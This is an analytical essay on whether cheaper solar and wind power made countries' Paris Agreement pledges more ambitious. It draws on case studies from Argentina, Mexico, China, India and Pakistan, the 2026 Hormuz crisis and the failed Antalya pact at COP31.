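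A three-quarters fall in solar costs raised Mexico's pledge by one and a half percentage points, because electricity was supposed to provide only 30% of the country's emissions cut. Cheap solar power doesn't directly reduce emissions from cattle, cement or lorries, at least until people run more things on electricity. This small effect is a reason to doubt that cheaper solar panels will transform national pledges.

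The method also has a conceptual problem. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that solar and wind were already competitive in Argentina and would probably have driven the growth of its power supply without extra money. If so, the additional solar farms belong in the forecast of what Argentina would do anyway, and a pledge of 351 million tonnes would be lower than the old one but no more ambitious. The calculation therefore shows how far a government would have to tighten its pledge just to keep it as ambitious as before costs fell.

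Still, researchers on the project could compare the calculation with what officials were doing. They interviewed people in the institutions responsible for energy and climate plans and studied how each country set its targets. Fraunhofer ISI's *Falling costs for renewables do not automatically lead to increased climate protection* reports no signs in any of the three countries that lower costs were leading to more ambitious targets.

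In Argentina, for example, a 2015 law set a target of 20% renewable power by 2025. Two years later, the government kept that target in a new energy plan, even though much lower cost projections were available. It also ran auctions in which companies competed to supply renewable power, and prices fell sharply from the first round to the next. The government then suspended auctions for large projects because the grid couldn't carry any more power.

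Eckstein, Kurdziel and colleagues (2020), in the volume that draws the three cases together, give several reasons why world prices had so little effect:

- Lenders charged renewable projects high interest rates, often higher than for fossil fuel projects, because they distrusted the local rules and politics.
- More solar and wind power required new transmission lines, so a cheaper solar farm didn't always mean a cheaper power system.
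- Governments kept changing the regulations and often preferred badly designed subsidies to a steady series of auctions.
- All three countries have large reserves of fossil fuels, and the industries that live on them had great influence over energy plans.

They call fossil fuel politics "pivotal" and found that energy ministries largely ignored the climate targets and sometimes worked against them. This fits the view that domestic conflict decides climate policy, but fits poorly with models in which a single government adjusts its pledge to the price of clean energy. Cheaper power stations may not change a pledge if the people who write it don't control the power stations.

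The study is a limited test. Its three countries are all rich in fossil fuels, so we would expect the price of renewables to matter least there. It also describes plans in 2020, before the second round of pledges was complete. The researchers expected the balance of argument to shift toward renewables as costs kept falling.

### What they pledged next

All three governments raised their targets within about two years.

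| Country | Pledge for 2030 when the study appeared | Pledge by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | at most 483 million tonnes (369 million with help) | at most 349 million tonnes |
| Indonesia | 29% below expected emissions (41% with help) | 31.9% (43.2% with help) |
| Mexico | 22% below expected emissions | 35% (40% with help) |

Argentina and Mexico raised their pledges by far more than cheap solar and wind power can explain, so the increases give little support to the idea that cheap technology raises ambition after a short delay. Mexico raised its pledge by 13 percentage points, but reinvesting its savings from cheaper solar and wind would have paid for only 1.5. Argentina's new emissions target was only slightly below the 351–356 million tonnes that its savings would have allowed, but it no longer asked for foreign help, and its old target without help had been 483 million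 tonnes.

Mexico's pledges also did not follow prices. In December 2020 it kept its 22% target but raised the emissions forecast from which it measured the cut, so the new pledge allowed slightly more emissions than the old one. It announced the 35% target in November 2022, at an event with the American climate envoy during that year's climate conference. Solar power had become a little cheaper in between, but Mexico's energy policy had not become more favorable to it. Diplomatic pressure seems a likelier cause of the higher target.

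Indonesia faced the same world prices and raised its pledge by three percentage points. The difference among the three must therefore have come from something they did not share.

### Promising solar farms and promising cuts

NDCs often contain targets for both renewable energy and emissions. Cheap solar panels can raise the renewable target a great deal while barely tightening the emissions target, so the renewable target alone can overstate how much more ambitious a pledge has become. By Nascimento and colleagues' figures, reinvesting the savings would have raised Argentina's 2030 renewable share from 26% to 38–43% but lowered its emissions limit by only 4–5%. In Mexico, 41% more renewable capacity came with only 2% lower emissions.

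A renewable target also does not cap total emissions. Argentina's officials expected electricity demand in 2030 to be between 161 and 218 terawatt-hours. If renewables supply 26% of it, other plants must supply 119 terawatt-hours in the low case and 161 in the high case. The country would meet the same target in both cases but burn much more gas in the high one.

States seem more comfortable promising to build clean energy than to give up fossil fuels. Tandon and Keating report that only a third of the new NDCs submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for moving away from fossil fuels. Joint negotiations between countries have stalled on the same issue.

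### Looking for price in the statistics

Nearly every country has made a climate pledge, and in 2020 Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum examined what the ambitious pledges in the first round had in common. They linked ambition to traits including a country's income, its earnings from fossil fuels, its vulnerability to climate change and how democratic it is. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, a study of 148 countries, Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) controlled for these four traits, none of which is the cost of clean technology.

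The omission makes sense, because a statistical comparison of countries can only detect the effect of something that differs between them, and all countries buy solar panels on much the same world market. If a fall in the world price led every government to promise 10% more, the countries would still rank in the same order, and the comparison would show no effect.

The cost of *using* the panels does differ, mostly because governments and companies in poorer countries borrow at higher interest rates. A better test would therefore be whether pledges rose most where solar power fell furthest below the local price of coal or gas. It would have to account for the fact that countries with cheap credit are also rich, and so differ from poor ones in nearly everything else that might affect a pledge. But a lack of money does seem to hold governments back. When the UNFCCC surveyed them in 2020 about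 what stopped them from pledging more, they mainly cited too little money to carry out the pledge and too little administrative capacity.

These studies also do not measure ambition in the sense of going beyond existing policies. Tørstad and Wiborg's score for each country is the warming that would follow if every state made an equally demanding pledge, judged by the standard of fairness most favourable to that country. Scores range from 1.2 °C to more than 5 °C. They chose this measure partly because it does not require guessing what a country would have emitted without its pledge. That makes it more reliable, but a country whose emissions are falling only because solar power is cheap could get an excellent score without doing anything extra.

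Comparing dates rather than countries has the opposite problem, because too much else happened at the same time. The second round coincided with the pandemic and the American return to the Paris Agreement. Rowan also found that countries strengthened their pledges more in that round if their political partners had made strong ones, which has no obvious connection with prices. The third coincided with the American exit. An effect of cheap technology in 2021 could therefore be mistaken for an effect of diplomacy, and the change of government in Washington could have hidden one in 2025.

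Falling prices may have had some effect on pledges, but the record rules out a large one unless something else of similar size offset it in the latest round. The American exit was too small to have done so.

### Pledges that are meant to be beaten

One defence of the pledges is that they understate what governments are willing to do. A government that misses its target loses more standing with voters and other states than it would gain by beating it, so it has reason to promise less than it expects to achieve.

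Falling prices make this worse at first. Suppose a government thinks its country will emit 90 units in 2030 if solar power stays expensive and 80 if it becomes cheap, and considers both equally likely. To be safe, it pledges to emit no more than 90. Solar power then becomes cheap and the country emits 80, so the pledge required nothing. Here the pledge was weak because the price was uncertain. Cheap solar power did make the government willing to do more, but only after it had written the pledge.

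Tørstad and Wiborg looked for this kind of caution. They scored each first-round NDC for vagueness on 20 points, such as which gases it covers and whether it depends on foreign help. They reasoned that a government unsure of what it can deliver will write a vague pledge and, if it is cautious, a modest one. Vaguer pledges were slightly less ambitious, by about 0.07 °C for each extra point of vagueness. That result held for one of their three measures of vagueness and disappeared when they used a stricter procedure to select the control variables.

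The pattern was clearer among democracies, where voters, courts and newspapers can punish a broken promise, and where vague pledges were less ambitious on all three measures. In the least democratic countries, vague pledges were if anything slightly more ambitious, as we might expect from governments that don't fear being held to their word. Tørstad and Wiborg also ran an experiment in Germany, Mexico, South Africa, Britain and the United States, asking members of the public to choose between climate agreements. They cared more about whether countries were likely to comply than about how much the agreement promised, so governments that pledge cautiously may be doing what their publics want.

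Vagueness has other causes, however. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have some of the vaguest pledges, and uncertainty about what they could achieve seems unlikely to be the main reason. Tørstad and Wiborg allow for deliberate vagueness in their theory but can't distinguish it from vagueness caused by uncertainty in the data.

The latest round of pledges also seems inconsistent with caution as the explanation. If governments were only being cautious, their pledges would lag behind prices and then catch up, because the government in the example can safely pledge 80 once it knows that solar power is cheap. Solar power had been cheap for several years by 2025, so the catching up should have been easy to see. Governments may have become unsure about other things, such as how fast demand for electricity will grow. But a state that still leaves itself a wide margin after ten years of better results than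 it expected is probably not acting out of caution alone.

Rogelj observes that the states on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. UNEP projected in 2025 that Turkey and Russia would both emit less than their pledges allowed, while Britain and Canada would miss targets that required deeper cuts than their policies would deliver.

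## Did cheap technology help states keep their pledges, or would they have built anyway?

A government that pledges less than it already expects to do will keep its word even if the treaty has no effect. Many pledges were like this, so we can't learn much from counting how many states kept them. We can learn more from what particular countries promised, what they built, when, and why.

China and India both met their main clean power pledges about five years early, and cheap solar panels were a large part of the reason. But both governments also had their own reasons to build, and most buyers in Pakistan and the United States weren't carrying out a pledge. National policies added to what falling prices alone would have achieved, but it is much harder to establish how many of those policies the Paris Agreement influenced.

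### China

In December 2020, President Xi Jinping promised that China would have at least 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar power by 2030. China passed that total in July 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 1,200 GW of solar alone and another 640 GW of wind, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026).

China aims to have 3,600 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2035, according to GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025*. It must add about 176 GW a year to reach that goal. It added 438 GW in 2025, according to *Accelerating the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (Borrero, Cui and colleagues, 2026), so it can keep its new pledge while building at less than half that pace.

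In the first half of 2026, China added 72 GW of solar, 66% less than a year earlier, and 39 GW of wind, 25% less, according to SustainabilityOnline's *China adds less solar, wind energy capacity in 2026*. Even this slower pace would be enough to meet its 2035 goal.

Panels were still cheap during the slump. *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel 2026) traces it to a change in how China pays for power. New solar farms used to receive a fixed price for their electricity. Now the government guarantees a lower price for a limited amount of capacity, and other projects have to find their own customers. Developers rushed to finish before the change. They added 93 GW in May 2025 and only 14 GW in June, and panel prices can't have moved enough in a month to explain that drop. Part of the drop came from developers finishing projects early, but in the first half of 2026 they were still building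 at about half the average monthly rate of 2024.

So cheap panels were not enough to keep China building at full speed. The price guarantee mattered a great deal, and the government could grant or withdraw it without consulting any other country.

China's government has strong reasons to want the clean energy industry to grow. Carbon Brief estimates that clean energy made up 11.4% of China's economy in 2025 and more than a third of its growth. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026), the state newspaper *Economic Daily* described faster building as a way to rely less on foreign energy and "seize the high ground in the global race" in low-carbon industries.

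International promises may still have had some influence. Xi told the United Nations in September 2020 that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would become carbon neutral before 2060. China installed about 80% of its solar capacity in the five years that followed. TaiyangNews' *CPIA* reports that the country's solar trade association counts more than 250 government policies on solar power in that period and links the early part of the surge to the two carbon goals. In April 2026, the government announced that it would judge provinces on 14 indicators of progress towards China's climate goals, including coal and oil use. Officials' careers depend on such evaluations, so an international promise can gain some force at home. But solar power was also becoming cheaper than coal power in China during those years, so we can't tell from the timing whether the promises or the falling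 cost mattered more.

Cheap solar panels have helped less with promises about emissions. Two researchers at a state think tank wrote in 2026 that China would struggle to meet its new targets for carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. China's emissions had been flat or falling for nearly two years but rose 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*.

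### India

Before the Paris conference, India pledged that 40% of its power capacity would be non-fossil by 2030. It reached that share in 2021. It then raised the target to 50% and, as Borrero and colleagues note, reached that five years early.

Solar panels make a capacity target easy to meet, because capacity measures what a plant could produce at full power rather than its actual output. Suppose a grid has 50 GW of coal plants that produce 65% of their maximum output and 50 GW of solar panels that produce 16.5%, the world average for solar. Half the grid's capacity is clean, but coal supplies 80% of its electricity. India doubled its solar and wind capacity between 2019 and 2024, to 146 GW, but got only 11% of its electricity from them in 2024.

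India had also announced a harder domestic target in February 2015, ten months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It aimed to have 175 GW of renewable power by 2022, including 160 GW of solar and wind. It still hadn't built that much solar and wind by 2024. Yet it met its international pledge years early, so the pledge can hardly have been what pushed it to build.

Indian coal production surged even as solar power grew, according to *'A shift no country can ignore'*, a *Guardian* article from December 2025 reprinted by e-mc2.gr.

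### Pakistan

In Pakistan, households, farms and factories have been importing Chinese solar panels and batteries because grid power is expensive and unreliable. Most of the emissions cut Pakistan pledged in 2021 depended on foreign money, but these buyers were spending their own. Battery imports rose 220% in 2025, to 4.6 gigawatt-hours, according to 周 (2026), *霍尔木兹海峡危机，意外带火了中国新能源*, an article on Chinese clean energy exports. That is enough for 460,000 home batteries of ten kilowatt-hours each. In April 2026, Pakistan imported 15 times as much battery storage as in April 2024.

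A Pakistani factory owner deciding whether to buy solar panels compares their price with the factory's electricity bill. The owner does not have to care about the climate or know that the government has made a pledge. Once panels are cheap enough, such purchases make the pledge easier to keep without the government doing anything, so very little of the progress can be credited to a treaty.

### The United States

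In March 2026, two months after the United States left the Paris Agreement, American buyers bought a record volume of Chinese solar products despite hostile federal legislation, according to PV Tech's *Chinese solar exports hit record 68GW in March 2026* (2026). 凤凰网's *中国清洁能源设备出口加速，CREA估算全周期可助全球减排约84亿吨* (2026) reports that Chinese clean energy exports to the United States were 13% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Nurmamat's *Why China's green exports to the US are suddenly surging* (2026) attributes the rise to war in the Middle East and to the growth of AI, which needs a lot of electricity.

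Renewable power also saves the United States money on fossil fuels, whether or not the country stays in a climate treaty. IRENA estimates these savings at $35 billion in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*.

The import record is weaker evidence than it looks. Tariffs had kept direct purchases from China low for years, so an order didn't have to be enormous to set a record. Congress also passed a law in 2025 that withdraws tax credits from solar and wind projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Some developers were probably buying early to qualify, and those purchases don't show that they would build as much without the credits.

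Federal policy clearly matters, as UNEP's higher projection of American emissions showed, but the policy changes behind that projection included dropping domestic subsidies and rules. There is little sign that leaving the Paris Agreement also affected what American companies built.

### What changed when the Strait of Hormuz closed

If governments and companies build clean energy mainly for security and savings, a threat to their fuel supply should make them build more of it. A war tested this in 2026. At the end of February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas had passed through the strait in 2025. No state's obligations under the Paris Agreement changed that month, so the treaty could not have caused a jump in clean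 energy orders.

China's exports of solar equipment jumped to 68 GW in March, double the February total and 49% above the previous record from August 2025. Fifty countries bought more than they ever had, and shipments to Africa rose 176% from February.

However, buyers had another reason to hurry, because the Chinese government was due to end a tax rebate on solar exports on 1 April. This raised the cost of panels by about 9%, according to Mongabay's *China solar exports hit all-time record in March* (2026). The New Year holiday had also depressed the February figures. Batteries and electric vehicles kept their rebates, so they offer a rough comparison. The table combines Carbon Brief's analysis of March exports with figures for the first nine months of the year from Myllyvirta's *China's clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil* (2026).

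| Chinese exports | March 2026 compared with February | January–September 2026 compared with 2025 | Tax rebate after 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | +99% | +22% | ended |
| Batteries | +37% | +39% | continued |
| Electric vehicles | +1% | +61% | continued |

In March, solar equipment exports rose far more than the other two, which suggests that the tax deadline caused much of the increase. Solar exports fell in April but were still 60% higher than in April 2025, so early buying doesn't explain all of the increase.

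Over nine months, electric vehicles grew most and solar least. We might expect this from an oil shock, because an electric car replaces petrol directly, while most countries burn little oil to make electricity. In the first month of the crisis, electric vehicle sales rose by more than 50% in France and Germany and by 200% in Brazil.

It is less clear that the war sped up clean energy trade as a whole. Myllyvirta estimates that China's clean energy exports from 2024 will avoid 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, those from 2025 will avoid 6.8 billion and, on current trends, those from 2026 will avoid 8.4 billion. That is growth of 36% in the year before the war and 24% in the year of the war. Growth might have slowed even more without the crisis, since the solar market was already slowing. World installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to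 pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Before the war, BloombergNEF had predicted that annual solar installations would fall in 2026 for the first time in two decades. In June, its lead solar analyst still thought this likely and saw only a limited effect from the fighting, according to pv magazine's *Solar slowing, BNEF asks what's next for the industry* (2026).

The pattern across regions fits the security motive better. South-east Asia depends heavily on Gulf oil, and its imports of Chinese clean energy products rose by almost 160% in the first nine months of 2026. The United States, the world's largest oil producer, bought only 13% more. Part of this difference has other explanations, since American tariffs hold imports down and Asian countries buy some parts for their own solar factories. EUCI's *China sees a record surge in solar exports* notes that many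 countries in Asia and Africa are building such factories.

Sellers also thought that their customers' motives had changed. At an October trade fair in Guangzhou, 周 reports, more foreign customers wanted to cut their energy costs or secure a basic supply of power than to help the environment. A manager at a Chinese battery company said that Europeans treat storage as an optional purchase, while customers in Africa and south-east Asia need it to live and do business. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his company did have enough orders to last until January.

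### How governments responded

Governments were less consistent than buyers. About 30 cut fuel taxes, by far the most common domestic measure, according to Carbon Brief's *Iran war analysis*. Cheaper petrol weakens the case for buying an electric car. Japan, Italy and South Korea turned to coal, at least temporarily. But E3G's *Countries recognise the resilience of renewables with coal in structural decline* reports that Indonesia's president set up a task force to build 100 GW of solar power by 2030. Climate Action Tracker's *Never let an energy crisis go to waste* describes the reaction of 40 governments as mixed.

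Borrero and colleagues noticed that places already far along with clean energy, such as China and the European Union, mostly responded by building more of it. Japan and Indonesia, which had built less, relied more on other fuels or suppliers. India was an exception because, despite recent growth in solar power, its government mainly bought more Russian oil and burned more coal in place of gas. Borrero and colleagues warn that it is too early to say what caused what.

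India's response shows a weakness of energy security as a motive for climate policy. A government worried about its imports wants energy from its own territory, and in India and China this includes coal. Sxcoal's *Renewables surge as Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy mix* reports that between March and July, solar generation in China grew more than three times as fast as coal generation, but India, Vietnam and South Korea all used more coal.

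China could also have gained from higher oil prices, because it sells most of the world's clean energy equipment and would have had more customers. Instead, it cut its fossil fuel imports sharply, which kept the oil price from rising as far as analysts had expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Evolution, Not Revolution* suggests that China did this because clean technology is only 6% of its exports, and countries that pay more for oil have less to spend on Chinese electronics and clothes. The Chinese government wants its solar and battery companies to grow, but not at the expense of the rest of the economy.

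Low prices did make this crisis different from the oil embargo of 1973, when governments could do little with solar power except pay for research. In 2026 they could order panels and install them within months. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* calls this the most important difference from earlier crises. Equipment already in place helped too. World generation from fossil fuels fell in March 2026 despite the closure, according to CREA's *Global fossil power generation fell after the Hormuz closure*. The solar and wind capacity added in 2025 alone could generate twice as much electricity as all the gas that used to pass through the strait.

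### Did Paris beat the forecasts?

Supporters of the Paris Agreement often compare what experts expected in 2015 with what happened. Lang does this in *How they got it wrong*, written for the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British advocacy group. He uses forecasts from the oil company BP and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

| | Forecast made in 2015 | Result |
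|---|---|---|
| Non-fossil share of the world's electricity | 38% by 2035 (BP) | 41% in 2024 |
| Solar capacity added in a year | less than 35 GW (IEA) | 553 GW in 2024 |
| Electric vehicles | IEA projection for 2024 | 40% above the projection |

The ECIU concludes that the Paris Agreement has had "a transformative global impact". It reports that growth in greenhouse gas emissions fell from 1.7% a year in the decade before the agreement to 0.32% a year afterwards. UNEP's 2026 summary, which Desdemona Despair reprints, finds a smaller slowdown, with the growth rate halving to 0.8% a year.

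The forecasting errors don't show that Paris made the difference. The IEA had been underestimating solar power for years before the conference, so its later forecasts would probably have been too low even without a treaty. Its main scenario in 2015 also took account of the pledges that states had already submitted for Paris. Countries went on to add about 16 times as much solar power a year as the agency expected, so keeping those pledges can't explain the difference.

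Forecasters also didn't foresee several other things that happened after 2015. According to Tandon and Keating, UNEP lowered its emissions projections in 2021 because of new policies, cheaper clean energy and the pandemic. We can't work out how much each contributed just from knowing that the earlier forecast was wrong. We also need to estimate what would have happened without one of them.

### Separating policy from price

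Researchers can make such an estimate for a national policy by comparing places that adopted it with similar places that didn't, or by comparing actual emissions with a projection of emissions without the policy. UNEP reviewed more than 220 policy evaluations for its 2026 report and found evidence that climate policies have an effect. Electricity-sector emissions averaged 9% below what they would have been without the policies, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026).

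This counts against the idea that cheap technology was the only cause. A country without the policy could have bought the same cheap panels, so the 9% should mostly be in addition to the effect of low prices. It may be too high for a typical policy, though, because researchers tend to study larger policies and journals prefer to publish results that show an effect.

The nine-point estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement, because governments adopt electricity policies for many reasons and the evaluations measure what a policy achieved, whatever prompted it. If the agreement prompted a third of these policies, and those were as effective as the rest, it would account for about three of the nine percentage points. If it prompted a tenth, it would account for less than one.

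The effect of Paris is harder to measure directly than Kyoto's because nearly every country joined within a few years. Aichele and Felbermayr could estimate Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without caps, but the few countries that never joined Paris, such as Iran, Libya and Yemen, are too unusual to serve as a comparison. Researchers can study smaller parts of the question, as Rowan did with pledges, but a stronger pledge does not show that a country built more solar farms.

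*Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that investment in solar power fell by 11.5% in 2025, while installations rose by more than 15%. Each dollar therefore bought about 30% more capacity than the year before. The growth came from cheaper equipment, or from building more in countries where costs are lower, rather than from more investment that year. Some of it may also reflect timing, since investors often pay for a solar farm in one year and switch it on in the next. IRENA's average cost of solar power hardly changed in 2025, which is a reason not to attribute the whole 30% to falling prices.

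### The case for Paris

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can reply that it helped make clean technology cheap, so the agreement and cheap technology are not rival explanations. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics, told the *Guardian* that the growth in clean energy would have been unlikely without the agreement. He argued that the 1.5 °C limit and the net-zero emissions goal had changed policy, finance, court cases and the rules of whole industries. In 2025, UNEP also credited the agreement with a key role in lower temperature projections and the growth of renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

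A common goal could lower prices by changing what investors expect. Suppose a battery factory costs $100 million to build. It will earn $150 million if governments keep supporting electric cars and $40 million if they withdraw that support. An investor who thinks these outcomes equally likely expects to earn $95 million and doesn't build. If the Paris Agreement persuades the investor that continued support is 60% likely, the expected earnings rise to $106 million and the investor builds. More factories then bring prices down for everyone.

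This effect is plausible but would be hard to detect, because a small shift in expectations leaves little evidence besides the factories. It is more plausible for electric cars, which were a tiny market in 2015, than for solar power, which had already become much cheaper by then.

The agreement also gave people inside each country a standard to cite. A campaigner or opposition politician can ask how a new coal plant fits a goal the government accepted. Lang counts more than three times as many framework climate laws and seven times as many national policy tools as in 2015. Some of this growth would have come anyway, since Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 and other countries were already copying it. Melnick found that governments pass more climate laws after other governments do, which also suggests that laws can spread without a treaty.

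Defenders also point out that no other functioning country followed the United States out of the agreement in either of Donald Trump's terms. That could be a sign of commitment, but governments have little reason to leave an agreement that lets them choose their own targets.

China is the hardest case for the defenders. Its emissions seemed to be levelling off at just under 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when Xi went to Paris in 2015. They then rose to 12.3 billion in 2024, as the government supported the economy with construction, steel and cement. This didn't break China's pledge, which was only that its emissions would peak by around 2030. China also built more clean energy than any other country, although its campaigners and courts have little power to hold the government to a treaty. If Paris encouraged Chinese companies to build more solar and battery factories, it was probably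 by persuading them that foreign customers would keep buying.

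## States agreed to build clean energy but not to give up fossil fuels

A government can build solar farms and burn more coal in the same year, as China did, and it can also negotiate over the two separately. At the UN's annual climate conferences (COPs, or "conferences of the parties"), governments have set clean energy targets fairly easily. They have promised only once, in 2023, to move away from all fossil fuels, and in 2026 they could not agree to repeat that promise.

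### From Dubai to Belém

In a single decision at COP28 in Dubai, governments agreed to work towards tripling renewable energy capacity and to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems (Down To Earth, 2026). The tripling goal has a 2030 deadline, and anyone can check it by counting solar farms and wind turbines. The fossil fuel promise has no schedule for any particular fuel or country.

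The 2023 agreement was still a large step. Saudi Arabia's objections had helped to keep fossil fuels out of final decisions for more than 25 years, according to an analyst quoted in *Turkey's final draft at UN climate talks doesn't mention the fossil fuels* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026). The order in which governments addressed the fuels gives some support to the idea that price matters. In Glasgow in 2021 they agreed to phase down coal power, which solar and wind could by then replace cheaply. They added oil and gas two years later, as electric cars were becoming affordable.

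Clean technology kept getting cheaper after 2023, but agreement became harder. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, some governments wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise. One draft offered three versions of the roadmap, but later drafts left it out because negotiators understood that Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept it, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The final package contained only voluntary initiatives to speed up national action, according to WRI, an environmental research institute. Brazil promised to write a roadmap itself, outside the formal talks.

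### How the Antalya pact failed

Turkey and Australia shared the presidency of COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026. They wanted all parties to adopt a *cover decision*, an overall political statement, which they called the Antalya pact. Saudi Arabia and Russia again opposed any reference to fossil fuels. The hosts then proposed a trade, as the climate researchers Peel and Bowen describe in allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026). The pact would not mention fossil fuels but would support electrification "with the greatest possible use of clean energy". Saudi Arabia seemed willing to accept this.

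The table tracks the main items through the drafts, based on Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) and Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026).

| | Earlier text | Final draft | After the pact failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Explicit call to transition away | Recalls the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels | The 2023 promise still stands |
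| Electricity's share of energy use | 35% by 2035, tied to tripling renewables | 35% by 2035, without that tie | A separate voluntary pledge |
| Money for adapting to warming | At least $120 billion a year by 2035 | Tripling, from an unstated baseline | No new commitment |

COPs decide by consensus, so a determined minority can block a text. At least 32 countries rejected this one, including the European Union, Britain and some of the countries most vulnerable to warming, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, called it "unconscionable" to adopt a climate text with no reference to fossil fuels. *Dette skjedde på COP31* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that Norway, a large oil and gas exporter, also refused to support the text.

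Many developing countries give a different account, which Chatterjee and Kung (2026) present in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. They report that many of these countries disliked the pact but were willing to adopt it, and that the EU brought it down by threatening to walk out. The developing countries thought the pact already favoured Europe's priorities and offered too little money. Some also thought it hypocritical for governments that were buying gas from Africa to demand a fossil fuel phase-out.

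The two sides disagree about who was in the majority. Inter Press Service reports that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm the Dubai promise. Chatterjee and Kung reply that negotiating groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand. These counts may concern different demands, since Inter Press Service describes the Dubai wording and Chatterjee and Kung describe a reference to Brazil's roadmap. If they concern the same demand, they can't both be right, because the talks have fewer than 200 parties. Chatterjee and Kung also rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the groups they list were divided. Several small island states rejected the pact, and Øvrebø reports that the group of least developed countries told the closing session that the text had no consensus.

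Neither account cites the electrification target as a cause of the dispute, which was over giving up fossil fuels and over money. Cheap solar panels do little to settle either issue, because they don't replace an exporter's oil revenue or pay for a sea wall.

The failure at COP31 was less complete than some headlines suggested. Shales (2026) writes in *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions* that this was the first time since 2009 that a COP had failed to agree on its main text, the cover decision. But the climate process doesn't require one, as Peel and Bowen point out, and the parties adopted many other decisions in Antalya. The Dubai agreement also remains in place, as Gulf News notes in *COP31 climate talks end without major deal* (2026).

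Governments that want to limit fossil fuels have also begun to organise elsewhere. Fifty-seven countries met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in 2026 to discuss moving away from fossil fuels, and more than 20 announced national roadmaps during COP31. Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign group that supports the roadmaps, concedes in *COP31* (2026) that many of them repackage existing policies without new dates for ending coal, oil or gas. Several of the countries involved, such as Finland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, have little or no oil and gas to give up. In his speech at the opening of COP31, Turkey's president announced two large new oilfields.

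### What the electrification pledge would change

The "35 by 35" pledge, made outside the pact, did much better. Around 80 countries signed it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), though other counts exceed 90. They aim to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use (the energy that reaches homes, vehicles and factories) from about 23% to 35% by 2035.

The target is ambitious. The International Energy Agency expects existing policies to reach only 28%, seven percentage points short. Closing that gap would require electrification to proceed four times as fast as it has since 2010, according to Joule Post's *COP31 35-by-35 Pledge Aims for 35% Electricity by 2035* (2026). But the target applies to the world as a whole, so no single country can be said to miss it. At the launch, Pakistan's representative welcomed the absence of binding national targets and extra reporting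 requirements, according to Carbon Brief.

States readily promise to build clean energy, but India is a partial exception. *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans* (Das, 2026) reports that India rejected the pledge on economic grounds and asked for more climate finance. India also resisted fossil fuel wording in the pact (Outlook India, *COP31 Stalls*, 2026), although Peel and Bowen list it among the supporters of Brazil's voluntary roadmap. India had met its own clean power pledge years early, so its refusal to sign doesn't show that it couldn't build clean power.

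The world could also reach 35% without burning less fuel. Suppose final energy use is 100 units today, of which 23 are electricity and 77 are mostly fuels burned directly. If total use grows to 120 units by 2035, a 35% share is 42 units of electricity, which leaves 78 units of everything else. Electric cars and heat pumps need less energy than the machines they replace, so total use may well grow more slowly than that, but the target doesn't guarantee it.

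The source of the electricity matters too. When COP31 Presidency (2026) launched the target in June, it described a shift from direct fossil fuel use to clean electricity, but the pledge does not oblige anyone to use renewables. A petrol car might emit 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and an electric one might use 0.18 kilowatt-hours. If all of that power comes from coal, at about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the electric car causes about 180 grams, so switching doesn't cut emissions. If coal supplies a fifth and renewables the rest, it causes about 36 grams. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics warned of the first case, saying that electrification based on coal and gas doesn't limit warming. Turkey and the head of the International Energy Agency replied that renewables provide 80% of new electricity, which is close to the second case.

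### Replacing fossil fuels or adding to them

In 2025, clean power met all the growth in the world's electricity demand, but global greenhouse gas emissions stayed about level with 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes.

States could agree to build clean energy without agreeing to give up fossil fuels because clean power that only meets new demand doesn't replace any fossil fuel, and because much of the world's emissions come from outside the power sector.

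A flat total is still an achievement if emissions would otherwise have risen, so measuring displacement means estimating what people would have burned without the clean power. In a 2012 study of most of the world's countries over about 50 years, the sociologist Richard York compared changes in fossil and non-fossil energy, adjusting for income, population and other factors. He found that each unit of non-fossil electricity displaced less than a tenth of a unit of fossil electricity. For energy as a whole, the figure was less than a quarter.

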